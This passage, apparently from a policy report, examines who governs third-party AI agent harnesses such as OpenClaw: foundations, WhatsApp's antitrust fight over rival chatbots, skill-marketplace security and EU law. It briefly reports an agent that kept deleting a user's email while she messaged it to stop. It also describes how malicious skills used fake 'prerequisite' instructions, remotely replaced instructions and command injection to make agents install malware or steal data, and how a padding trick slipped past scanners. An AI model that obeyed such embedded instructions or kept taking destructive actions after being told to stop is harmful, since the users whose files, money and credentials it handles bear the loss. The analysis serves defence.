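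The two foundations also control different things. OpenClaw's Foundation publishes a finished product whose defaults take effect when someone installs it. MCP's influence comes mostly from compatibility, since a harness that doesn't follow the standard can't connect to other people's MCP servers. But compatibility doesn't require safe behaviour. MCP's specification recommends that a person be able to refuse an agent's tool calls, but a harness without this safeguard can still connect, because the server receives the same request whether or not anyone approved it.

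### Could merger reviewers have intervened?

OpenAI hired only Steinberger and bought nothing, which is the smallest kind of acqui-hire. Other deals for agent makers have involved far more money. In July 2025, Google hired the chief executive and some researchers from Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, and paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Anthropic had cut Windsurf's access to Claude a month earlier. Days after Google's deal, Cognition, another maker of coding agents, bought the rest of the company.

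Meta took the conventional route in December 2025, when it announced that it was buying Manus, the maker of a general-purpose agent that ran on other companies' models. The agent was a third-party harness in much the same position as OpenClaw. The Chinese government intervened under its investment and technology export rules because the founders had started the business in China before moving it to Singapore. Those rules serve national interests, so the case gives little indication of what a competition authority would do.

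Competition authorities can sometimes treat hiring as a merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders of the AI company Inflection and most of its staff, and licensed its models. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority ruled that this was a merger because Microsoft had in effect acquired a team and its know-how. It cleared the deal because it found no realistic prospect of a serious loss of competition.

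The OpenClaw case is much harder to fit into that framework. Steinberger was one person, the project was losing money, and OpenAI's competitors could use all the same code. A reviewer that found a problem would still have few remedies. It could not order Steinberger to work for somebody else, and requiring OpenAI to license the code would achieve nothing because the code is already under a free licence. The most useful condition would probably limit his role, for example by barring him from OpenClaw's decisions about rival model providers.

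OpenAI has also gained influence through donations, computing support and its staff's work. None of these is a merger, even if together they give the company more influence than buying shares would have. Merger reviewers also mainly protect competition. They could object if OpenAI made Claude work badly in OpenClaw, but they would ordinarily have no authority over a default setting that let agents delete people's email.

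### Shared safety defaults and the influence of sponsors

A foundation can set safety defaults for users of competing models more easily than any sponsor can. If the next release of OpenClaw turned the sandbox on by default, new users of Claude, GPT and open-weight models would all get it. The Foundation claims that people create 4.5 million new "claws" every week. It doesn't define a claw, and the figure may include short-lived tests, but even a tenth of that number would make changing the default worthwhile.

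The Foundation also brings together security work that each company would otherwise do alone, most of which a small harness maker could not afford. It convenes councils on agent identity, testing and the use of agents in business. Atlassian and other companies have pressed for better audit records and safer handling of passwords, and OpenClaw Enterprise grew out of similar cooperation.

Sponsors can steer the project in return, partly through employees who write some of the code that decides what an agent may do. On 11 May, for instance, one OpenAI maintainer worked on how the Codex plugin handles destructive actions by default, and another changed the OpenAI login to use a ChatGPT account by default. OpenAI's employees are a sensible choice for this work because they know Codex best. The login change also suits OpenAI because it sells ChatGPT subscriptions.

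There is little evidence so far that OpenAI has used its position against other model companies. OpenClaw still supports their models, and a Hugging Face employee maintains its support for local models. On 25 May, Red Hat's maintainer was working on permission checks for commands from Claude. If OpenAI started to favour itself, the early signs would probably be small, such as slower fixes for Anthropic's models or new features that reach ChatGPT months before OpenClaw. Outsiders could look for both in the public record of changes.

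Even if the sponsors favour one supplier, they may still push for stronger safety. OpenAI's harness restricts file and network access by default, and Red Hat and Microsoft sell to businesses that want strict controls. Some of the resistance comes from users. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that users complained about tighter limits on the agent's workspace. Steinberger called it a "hard game" to balance convenience against a default that is safe enough.

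The sandbox is the most important setting, and the August README still leaves it off by default for convenience. The Foundation could turn it on by default in the next release without permission from any government or model company, though anyone who found it a nuisance could turn it off again.

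## Can messaging platforms decide which agents reach users?

People direct their agents through chat apps that neither the OpenClaw Foundation nor a model company controls. In January 2026 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, used its control of the app to shut out nearly every general-purpose AI assistant except its own. Competition authorities in several countries then made Meta readmit the rival assistants. Meta cited capacity rather than safety as its reason for the ban, but a platform that wanted to exclude unsafe agents would use the same power and face the same authorities.

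### Two ways to connect an agent

An agent can connect to WhatsApp through a person's own account or through the official interface for businesses, the WhatsApp for Business API. WhatsApp's terms require a company using the API to create a business account and link it to an account in Meta's Business Manager. ChatGPT reached WhatsApp users through the API, and people messaged it as they would a business.

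OpenClaw takes the other route and joins its owner's account as a linked device.

| | Business API | Linked personal account |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for it | A company with a business account | The owner of the phone number |
| What Meta can see | Message counts by phone number and country, with a separate label for AI providers | Who exchanges messages and how often, but not the encrypted text |
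| What Meta can limit | Kinds of message, prices, and when a business may write | Linked devices, and accounts that behave like spammers |
| What Meta can revoke | Access to the API | The linked device or the whole account |

Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) classifies an assistant's ordinary replies as "service messages", which a business can send only in response to a user and within a 24-hour window. Meta can also demand usage reports and close accounts that break its terms, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* (2026).

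The dispute over rival assistants concerns only the business API, so Meta's ban did not obviously cover the freelancer who directs OpenClaw from her own account, and the orders against Meta do not obviously protect her. But to block OpenClaw in general, Meta would have to distinguish the software from a person typing on a laptop, and an agent that answers its owner a few times a day produces little activity that Meta could use to tell the two apart.

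### Which harms can a chat platform prevent?

A platform is well placed to stop harm done through its own messages. An account that writes to thousands of strangers stands out by its volume, even if encryption hides the text, and recipients can block or report it. The 24-hour window also makes spam harder, because an assistant cannot use service messages to start a conversation. Registration helps against impersonation, since Meta can check whether an account that uses a bank's name belongs to the bank. If an agent defrauds many people, Meta can close its account after the first complaints and protect those it has not yet reached.

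The platform can't see what an agent does on the user's computer. When Summer Yue messaged her OpenClaw agent to stop deleting her email, the chat service could deliver her message, but the deletions passed between her computer and her mail provider. If the platform had cut the agent off, the agent could have kept deleting email, and Yue would have been unable to message it. Message volume would also have been a poor warning sign, because an agent can do a lot of damage while sending its owner few messages.

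### Meta's ban and the orders to lift it

WhatsApp's business terms placed no limit on general-purpose assistants until 15 October 2025, when Meta introduced terms that barred AI providers from the API if AI was "the primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" on offer. A travel company could keep its booking bot, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft discontinued their WhatsApp chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation* (2026).

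Italy and Brazil acted before the EU. Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had added its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp. As escadas recounts in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, the authority widened that case to cover the new terms and imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. Brazil's authority, CADE, suspended the policy there in January and backed its order with daily fines of R$250,000.

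Meta let rival AI chatbots onto WhatsApp where it had to, then began charging them. Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp* gives the Italian price as $0.0691 per message from 16 February. On 4 March, Meta opened the WhatsApp API to AI assistants for a fee across the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), less than a month after the European Commission threatened interim measures of its own. Dataconomy reports that the offer was for 12 months, at €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message depending on the country.

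At those prices, a user who received 20 messages a day would have cost the provider between €29 and €79 over 30 days, excluding the cost of running the model. Meta charged for each message, so a provider paid three times if its assistant split one answer into three messages. An agent that reported its progress during a long task would have been especially expensive.

The European Commission (2026) said on 15 April that the fees seemed to exclude rivals just as the ban had. It planned to order Meta to restore the old terms, and it extended its case to Italy. Meta stopped charging in the EEA on 13 May. Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* describes this as an offer of one free month, which would have ended in mid-June.

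On 9 June, the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the WhatsApp terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The Commission had imposed interim measures only once before under its current powers, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

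Türkiye followed a similar course. The Turkish Competition Authority's *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure* (2026) records a decision made on 14 May and announced in June. Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye opens probe into Meta's AI practices, imposes interim measure* (2026) reports that Meta had one month to open WhatsApp to rival chatbots, but Meta's pricing page gives 15 October as the date it did so.

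That page shows how the rules stood in mid-October. They depend on the country code of the user's phone number.

| User's number | Does Meta admit rival general-purpose assistants to the API? | Charge for their replies |
|---|---|---|
| EEA, including Italy | Yes | None since 13 May |
| Türkiye | Yes | None |
| Brazil | Yes | Per message, since 11 March |
| Anywhere else | No | Not applicable |

Meta has therefore kept the ban wherever no authority has forced an exception. Users in the United States still cannot message ChatGPT through WhatsApp's official interface.

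### How did the Commission answer Meta's arguments?

The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments about technical strain and about whether rivals needed WhatsApp, and denied that the fees had restored meaningful access.

Meta had said that chatbots burdened its systems with extra messages and needed a kind of support the company was not ready to provide. General-purpose bots may well send more messages than shops do. But Meta later offered to carry the same traffic for a fee, which suggests that its systems could handle it. A cap on each provider's messages would also have reduced the load without excluding anyone. Like Anthropic's restrictions on third-party harnesses, Meta's ban was based on the type of product rather than the load it caused.

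The argument about necessity is stronger, because people can use ChatGPT through its own app or website. Its legal weight depends on whether Meta refused access or withdrew it. The law firm Steptoe explains that a dominant company's refusal to start supplying a rival is generally unlawful only if the rival cannot do without the supply. Authorities can more easily condemn a company for withdrawing access it had already granted, especially to something it had voluntarily opened to others. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said that the Commission was only asking Meta to return to its own earlier practice.

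Steptoe nevertheless expects the main investigation to depend on whether access is "genuinely indispensable", which is hard to reconcile with its own distinction. But in a February 2025 case about Android Auto, Google's software for car displays, the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing access to a platform built for outside developers can be unlawful even if they could manage without it. Meta built the business API for other companies, so the ruling should help the Commission.

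Meta has a better case on price than it did in June. ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) quotes Meta's complaint that the order was "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". On 1 October Meta resumed charging all other businesses, such as hotels and banks, for the service messages that AI providers in the EEA get free. The final decision could sensibly let Meta charge AI providers the same price as other businesses, which would also give providers a reason to limit how many messages they send.

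Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta. Ferrari and Hirst (2026), in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, describe the case as a test of the Commission's rare use of interim measures. The appeal still appears to be pending. Steptoe points to a precedent that should worry the Commission. In 2001, the court suspended the Commission's interim measures against the data company IMS Health within months, and the Commission later withdrew them. Unless the court suspends the Meta order or the Commission withdraws it, the order will last until the main investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

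### What would an acceptable safety rule look like?

A platform that can exclude unsafe agents can also exclude a competitor's agent by calling it unsafe. Meta would have a motive to do this because it has its own assistant and, since June, its own agent for businesses. It would gain from strict rules on other companies' agents even if those rules made no one safer.

Its October 2025 terms would have made a poor safety rule because they allowed a travel bot that could take a customer's booking but excluded a chatbot that mostly answered questions and made images. PPC Land also points out that the phrase about "primary" functionality let Meta decide which products broke the rule.

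A better rule would set published limits on conduct that Meta can observe. It could require an agent to identify itself as AI and name the company responsible for it. It could also cap messages to people who have not messaged the agent first, and suspend any agent whose complaint rate exceeds a set threshold. Meta could not check whether an agent runs in a sandbox. It could ask for an independent audit, but that would give little assurance about a self-hosted agent, because the owner can change the settings the next day.

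The rule would also have to cover Meta AI. Because Meta AI is built into WhatsApp and does not reach users as an outside business does, a rule written for "users of the API" would cover every assistant except Meta's. Even a rule that covered every assistant could favour large companies. If each provider needed a €200,000 audit, OpenAI and Meta could easily pay for it, but the cost could shut out a small company like the maker of Luzia, a Spanish assistant that operated on WhatsApp.

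Excluded providers would need an explanation and a quick appeal to someone outside Meta. The Commission took almost five months from the start of the full ban to order access, and a start-up that depended on WhatsApp might not survive that long. If Meta suspects fraud, it should be able to suspend the agent before the appeal, because waiting would expose more people to the fraud.

The Commission's reasoning seems compatible with a rule like this. It objected to Meta excluding a whole category of rivals without a convincing justification, and it is not known to have rejected any argument about dangerous agents. Under the Android Auto ruling, a dominant company may also refuse access that would compromise the security or integrity of its platform. Spam and fraud on WhatsApp plausibly fit that exception. An agent that might delete its owner's email is a harder case because the mailbox isn't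 part of WhatsApp.

For now, the interim order restricts Meta more than the reasoning behind it does. Meta can presumably still enforce conduct rules that were in its terms before October 2025. Adding a condition for AI assistants would change those terms, so Meta would be wise to get the Commission's agreement first.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets duties for the largest platforms, did not provide a ready answer, because its duty to open messaging services covers rival messaging companies, not AI assistants on a business API, as Steptoe notes. The Commission did use the Act against Google in July, issuing binding measures on how Android must work with AI assistants, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. Google may therefore face the same conflict, with more at stake for safety, because an assistant connected to a phone's operating system could do much more than exchange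 messages.

### Where could users go?

When Meta closed WhatsApp to rival chatbots, people could still use ChatGPT, Copilot or Perplexity through the companies' own apps and websites. ChatGPT users could also link their accounts to WhatsApp before the cut-off, according to *WhatsApp tightens terms to bar third-party AI chatbots* (Preston, 2026). Nobody seems to have published how many users moved to those apps and websites and how many stopped using the chatbots.

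If Meta started blocking linked devices, OpenClaw's users could get around the block even more easily, by connecting the same gateway to Telegram, Signal or another of its many channels, or by using its browser dashboard. Their memories, skills and permissions would stay where they were, so changing the chat channel is much less disruptive than changing the harness.

Rivals may still need WhatsApp, despite Meta's argument that they do not, because competition depends on people who will try an assistant only if it is already in an app they use. A small company may have no other cheap way to reach them. This helps explain why Interaction, the start-up behind the assistant Poke, was "very happy" with the order, as *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports. Safety depends more on people who want an agent with few restrictions, and they will install another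 app to get one, so WhatsApp can be a weak place to control what agents do on users' computers even if it is important enough for Meta to harm competition through it.

Switching platforms is harder for someone who uses an agent against other people. A fraudster can move an agent from WhatsApp to Telegram in minutes but cannot bring along the people it was writing to. PPC Land reports that 99% of smartphone owners in Brazil have WhatsApp installed, so a fraudulent agent that lost its WhatsApp account would lose its easiest route to almost all of them.

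## Can skill marketplaces keep harmful skills out?

A skill marketplace stores the skills themselves and can inspect them before anyone installs them, whereas a chat platform carries only the messages between a user and an agent. ClawHub, which a Foundation employee runs, has removed or marked the skills from the first big attacks of early 2026, but some harmful skills got through afterwards. Its scanners rarely flag the same skills, and users can install skills without using ClawHub.

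### How can plain text act like a program?

If an agent has permission to run commands, the sentence "download this helper and run it" in a skill has the same effect as a line of code.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) traces this weakness to the skill format itself, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and later handed to the Agentic AI Foundation. The skill author's instructions and any text the skill loads reach the model in the same form, so the model can treat the loaded text as instructions. A well-built database prevents the equivalent problem by keeping its commands separate from the data people enter. A skill's author also writes the description that the model uses to choose a skill, so an attacker can word it to match tasks that involve money or passwords.

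An author can list the tools a skill needs, but the format does not require a harness to enforce the list. Claude Code uses the list when authorising tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK ignores it. Scripts inside a skill are even harder for the model to judge, because the agent normally runs them without reading them and receives only their output.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that no antivirus engine flagged. The package contained almost no code, but its instructions required the user to download and run a program from elsewhere that was malware.

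### The ClawHavoc campaign

According to The Hacker News (2026), the only requirement for publishing on ClawHub at the start of 2026 was a GitHub account at least a week old. An attacker could open an account, wait a week, and upload hundreds of skills. One publisher, hightower6eu, did roughly that, and VirusTotal judged all 314 skills it analysed from the account to be malicious.

For *ClawHavoc* (2026), the security company Koi used an OpenClaw bot to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube downloaders and Gmail tools, and 29 had names similar to ClawHub's to catch people who mistyped it.

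The attack relied on a professional-looking "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install something before using the skill. Windows users got a ZIP archive with a password, which keeps antivirus scanners from looking inside. The archive contained a program that recorded keystrokes. Mac users got a script to paste into the Terminal app. It downloaded a second script, which downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer copies saved passwords, browser data, documents and more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

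The other six malicious skills used different methods. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market, with one line among hundreds that gave the attacker control of the computer. A reviewer who read only the installation instructions would have missed that line.

### Why did the early counts differ so much?

Other security teams soon published their own figures. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Snyk by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), confirmed 76 malicious skills. *ClawHavoc*, from the Chinese security company Antiy's CERT, counted at least 1,184.

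| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857, everything then on ClawHub | 341 (11.9%) | A researcher validated every finding |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 (about 7.7%) | Continued scanning as ClawHub grew |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, including deleted skills | 76 (1.9%) | Only cases that staff had time to confirm by hand |
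| Antiy CERT | Skills that had ever appeared on ClawHub | At least 1,184 | Running total, including removed skills |

The figure of 76 is a minimum because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had not reviewed all 534 skills (13.4%) in which their scanner found at least one critical problem. Antiy CERT's total is the largest partly because it includes skills that ClawHub had already taken down. After the removals, 3,498 skills remained.

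All these figures count uploads, not attackers or victims. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted a copy republished under another name as a separate skill. An attacker who uploads the same file 300 times under different names can therefore double a marketplace's apparent infection rate without harming anyone else. Download numbers don't solve this problem, because attackers can inflate them.

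### How ClawHub checks a skill

Steinberger first let signed-in users report skills, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three people had reported. The system was quick to build, but it worked only after someone had noticed the harm, and anyone with four accounts could use it to hide a rival's legitimate skill.

In February, OpenClaw began working with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that combines the results of many antivirus engines. OpenClaw described the process as follows:

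1. ClawHub packs the skill into a ZIP file in a standard way, together with details of its publisher and versions.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the package, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character.
3. It looks up the fingerprint in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed that exact package, ClawHub uses the existing result.
4. Otherwise it uploads the package. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini model, reads the instructions and scripts and describes what they would do.
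5. ClawHub approves a benign skill, puts a warning on a suspicious one, and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
6. It scans every active skill again each day.

The fingerprint saves time but does little against copies. Bitdefender, another security company, found attackers republishing malicious skills under slightly different names, according to The Hacker News. The package includes the publisher's details, so even an exact copy from a new account gets a new fingerprint, and the analysis in step 4 has to catch it.

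OpenClaw called the scanning "not a silver bullet" and warned that a carefully written prompt injection could pass. By the end of May, ClawHub had also begun searching skills' code for dangerous patterns and running NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which assesses the risks in a skill's instructions and the powers it requests. ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, then used a language model, usually GPT-5.5, to reach a verdict based on the scanners' results and information about the skill's origin.

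### What got past the checks

Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. A single account published two of them on 17 May. These used the same kind of fake prerequisite as the ClawHavoc skills from February, but with a new server and a different data-stealing program. ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other.

A third skill carried the original Atomic Stealer attack at the start of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files to save time. The security company JFrog exposed this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

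The other two contained no conventional malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokers. Each time someone used it, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The second, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet so the operator could buy a new token cheaply before its public launch.

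OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Five examples don't establish a failure rate, and Unit 42's owner, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such skills, including a product from Koi. But the TradingView skills of 17 May are damaging evidence against ClawHub's scanning, because they used a trick that was more than three months old and that the scanning was introduced to stop.

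Li, Wu and colleagues cite a campaign that stole cloud passwords and other credentials from developers' computers. It ran throughout July and reached more than 1.7 million installations of malicious skills before anyone disrupted it.

### How reliable are the scanners?

The largest comparison of ClawHub's scanners, *ClawHub Security Signals* by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, covers VirusTotal, the code-pattern scanner and SkillSpector on 67,453 skills as of 31 May. The researchers have a stake in the scanners because they work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the marketplace, and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector.

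At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of these skills, more than half. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner, and 468 had flags from all three. Some of this disagreement was unavoidable because SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, while VirusTotal flagged 5,225 and the code-pattern scanner 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had also flagged everything the other two did, at least 71% of flagged skills would have had only one flag. But agreement was also close to what chance would produce, so the different numbers of flags don't explain all of the disagreement.

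Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they check for different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 73% and SkillSpector only 7%. But SkillSpector had no result for 192 of them and flagged all of the other 14, so the gap is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. A better example is a skill for controlling Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. ClawScan marked it suspicious because it could also take commands through Telegram without clearly disclosing this. That might concern a user, but it wouldn't be grounds for an antivirus engine to flag the skill.

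None of this shows which scanner is right, since ClawScan's verdict is also automated. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two people with security experience review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They settled disagreements by discussion and decided that 69 skills deserved a flag. The table gives the results, weighted to represent the 276 skills the sample came from.

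| Scanner | Skills deserving a flag that it flagged | Its flags that the reviewers agreed with | Acceptable skills it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61% | 67% | 81% |
| Code-pattern scanner | 22% | 75% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% | 85% |

Even among the skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers would have flagged 24%. A flag in this study meant that a skill raised a definite concern worth a person's attention, which includes weak privacy protection as well as theft, so these figures do not mean that VirusTotal misses three-quarters of malware. The files of the 276 skills had also not changed since March, so these skills may not be typical of ClawHub.

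Ordinary users leave too little feedback to make up for gaps in marketplace screening. ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June, and Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of the June listings had no stars or comments. Most of the listings without feedback contained signs that the skill could run commands, reach the network or use some other sensitive capability.

### Why most alarms can be false

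More than a third of the skills in Xiong and Zhang's sample should have been flagged. Outright malware is probably much rarer, and the rarer it is, the less an alarm can be trusted.

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. A scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 malicious skills and 495 harmless ones (5% of 9,900), so only about 15% of the 585 flagged skills are malicious. The other 10 malicious skills get through.

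If 1,000 of the 10,000 skills were malicious, the same scanner would raise 900 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. A scanner that looked accurate in February, during ClawHavoc, could therefore produce mostly false alarms after the attackers left, even if nobody changed it.

A marketplace could block only the skills that two scanners both flag. If the second scanner were equally good and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, both would flag 81 malicious skills and about 25 harmless ones. About 77% of the blocked skills would be malicious, but 19 malicious skills would get through, compared with 10 with one scanner. Real scanners may share blind spots, which would make this tradeoff worse. ClawHub warns about suspicious skills and blocks only malicious ones, which is reasonable, but users who see warnings on more than a third of all skills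 will probably learn to ignore them.

Checking a flagged skill against the project it came from can remove many false alarms. A command that looks alarming alone may make sense in a project for managing servers. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 different skills from ClawHub, two other marketplaces and GitHub. It took cases that both Cisco's skill scanner and a GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged, and used a model to compare each skill with its project's documentation and code. Of 2,887 cases, only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

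That result probably overstates how safe the rest were. Two researchers checked 18 of the projects by hand and judged all of them benign, but with a sample that small, the true rate of harmful projects could be as high as 15%. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill. The study left ClawHub's skills out of this test because they have no linked GitHub project, so ClawHub would have to ask publishers for one to use the method. The checks themselves are affordable, at about one cent each.

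### Harmless authors, dangerous skills

A skill can also be dangerous because its author made a mistake. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) looked for such mistakes in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March. One travel skill, for example, inserts a city name into a command without checking the name. If an attacker sends an email with a command in place of the city name, the agent may pass it to the skill and the computer may run it.

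Automated tools flagged 848 skills for flaws of this kind, and manual review confirmed that 315 were exploitable. The tools also found 1,555 skills that relied on outside software with a publicly known flaw, but an agent's input could reach the flawed part in only 47 of them. A marketplace that warned about all 1,555 would make the more serious problems harder to notice.

Li, Guo and colleagues then attacked 200 of the flagged skills through a live agent using the older model GPT-4o mini, and 97 of the attacks succeeded. In 95 of those, the attacker's command ran in the agent's own shell, the program that interprets typed commands, before the skill had started. When the researchers gave the agent a tool that started programs without a shell, only 10 of the 97 attacks still worked. A harness maker could make that change for every skill at once, but ClawHub could not have made it by checking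 skills more carefully.

Authors seldom fix their skills. Six months later, 83% of the 381 skills with a confirmed risk of any kind were still on ClawHub. Authors had upgraded or removed the flawed third-party software in only 1.7% of the cases that researchers could recheck, although 55% of the affected skills had received a new version in the meantime.

### Ways round the marketplace

Money-radar shows the first way around ClawHub's checks. Its publisher could change the recommendations at any time by editing a file on a website. The package on ClawHub stayed the same, so a daily scan of it would find nothing new. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills depended on outside content that could control the agent. One of these, a skill for the agent social network Moltbook, regularly replaced its own instructions with whatever Moltbook's site supplied. Anyone who controlled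 the site could have given new instructions to every agent that used the skill.

A publisher can also change a skill after a user has approved it. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that approval is tied to the skill's name, not to a specific version, so the old permission also covers new instructions. ClawHub scans new versions, but a user who approved a calendar tool may never learn that a later version reads email.

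Some marketplaces list skills that they don't store. Skills.sh sends users to the author's GitHub project, and if the author has abandoned the account name, someone else may be able to claim it and put harmful files at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that were vulnerable to this kind of takeover. ClawHub avoids the problem by distributing its own copies.

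Users can also skip marketplaces and install a skill directly from a repository or folder. In Holzbauer and colleagues' collection, 91,583 skills came only from their search of GitHub. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found malicious skills there too. ClawHub can protect people who look there for a safe skill, but it can't stop someone who wants a harmful skill from sharing one with friends.

### Verified publishers, signatures and fixed versions

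According to Li, Wu and colleagues, no skill marketplace ties publication to a verified identity. Requiring one would have made ClawHavoc harder to carry out, since a banned attacker would have needed a new identity instead of just a new GitHub account. It would also exclude some honest volunteers who prefer to stay anonymous. A limit on uploads from new accounts would burden those volunteers less, and it would have slowed hightower6eu's uploads.

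A digital signature lets a user's computer check that a package came from a particular publisher and that nobody has altered it since. By the end of May, ClawHub had only proposed signing. Signatures would not stop a malicious publisher from signing a malicious skill, and they may also fail if an attacker takes over an honest publisher's account. In March 2026, attackers took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and released harmful versions that a check of the publisher's identity would not have exposed.

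Naming an exact version would have helped in that case, because projects that named an earlier version of axios kept getting it. A harness could do the same for skills by tying the user's approval to a skill's fingerprint and asking again when the fingerprint changes. But users who stay on an old version miss later repairs. Li, Guo and colleagues found that 78% of the skills with flawed outside software already had the problem when they were published, often because their developers had copied old version numbers. Exact versions therefore need to be paired with warnings about newly discovered flaws.

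None of these measures would have stopped money-radar, because its publisher never needed to change the package. A marketplace could require skills to include all their instructions, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend to developers. But some skills have to fetch data, such as weather forecasts, and the model receives fetched data and fetched instructions as the same kind of text. A sandbox that limits which sites an agent can reach is therefore a necessary second defence.

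### Would a model company do better?

OpenAI's store for ChatGPT plugins, which operated from 2023 to 2024, was much stricter than ClawHub. Li, Wu and colleagues report that every plugin had to pass automated and human checks before publication. A plugin ran on its maker's server instead of the user's computer, and ChatGPT could use only the operations the maker had listed in advance. A plugin therefore could not install Atomic Stealer on a Mac the way a skill can.

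OpenAI closed the system in April 2024 after few developers and users adopted it. Li, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the programming knowledge it required and its inability to handle complicated procedures, rather than to the review. Skills solved both problems by letting anyone describe a procedure in ordinary language, but this also made them harder to check.

A marketplace owned by a large company can still vet skills poorly. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, which found weak checks, publishers using whatever names they liked, and changes on the publisher's server after Amazon had approved a skill. Five years later, money-radar exploited the last of these weaknesses on ClawHub.

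A model company has a bigger advantage when it also runs the harness. A skill used through Anthropic's API runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's computers, so Anthropic can limit the damage from a harmful skill that reviewers missed. In Claude Code, the same skill can have all the user's privileges unless the user turns on isolation. For skills on people's own machines, Anthropic's guidance is to "only install Skills from trusted sources", which leaves the user to decide whom to trust.

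## Do existing laws reach the makers of harnesses?

When a marketplace fails to stop a harmful skill, the law determines who is liable for the damage. Suppose that in December 2026 a freelancer in France runs OpenClaw on her own laptop with the sandbox off. She pays an American company for access to its model and has installed a free invoice skill from ClawHub. The skill contains an instruction to upload a "backup" to a server that a criminal controls, and the agent sends her clients' invoices and bank details there.

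The criminal broke the law but may be impossible to find. Of the others involved, the freelancer has the clearest legal duties over this theft, and the people who wrote and published the harness have very few. The relevant laws mostly apply to those who train models, supply software commercially or use AI for certain sensitive purposes, and the OpenClaw Foundation can plausibly claim to do none of these.

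### One agent, two regulated objects

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models and AI systems, but has no category for agents or harnesses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent built on another company's model therefore creates two regulated objects, the model and the system, which may have different providers. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also applies both sets of rules to agents, but calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary".

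As the model's provider, the American company must document the model and give information to businesses that build on it. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, the company must also manage serious risks, including those from the model's use in agents. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and tool use when it decides whether the model poses systemic risk. But the company does not have to inspect the freelancer's harness or check whether her sandbox is on.

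A harness maker could become a model provider by modifying a model, but only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier can't estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Connecting OpenClaw to a model involves no training.

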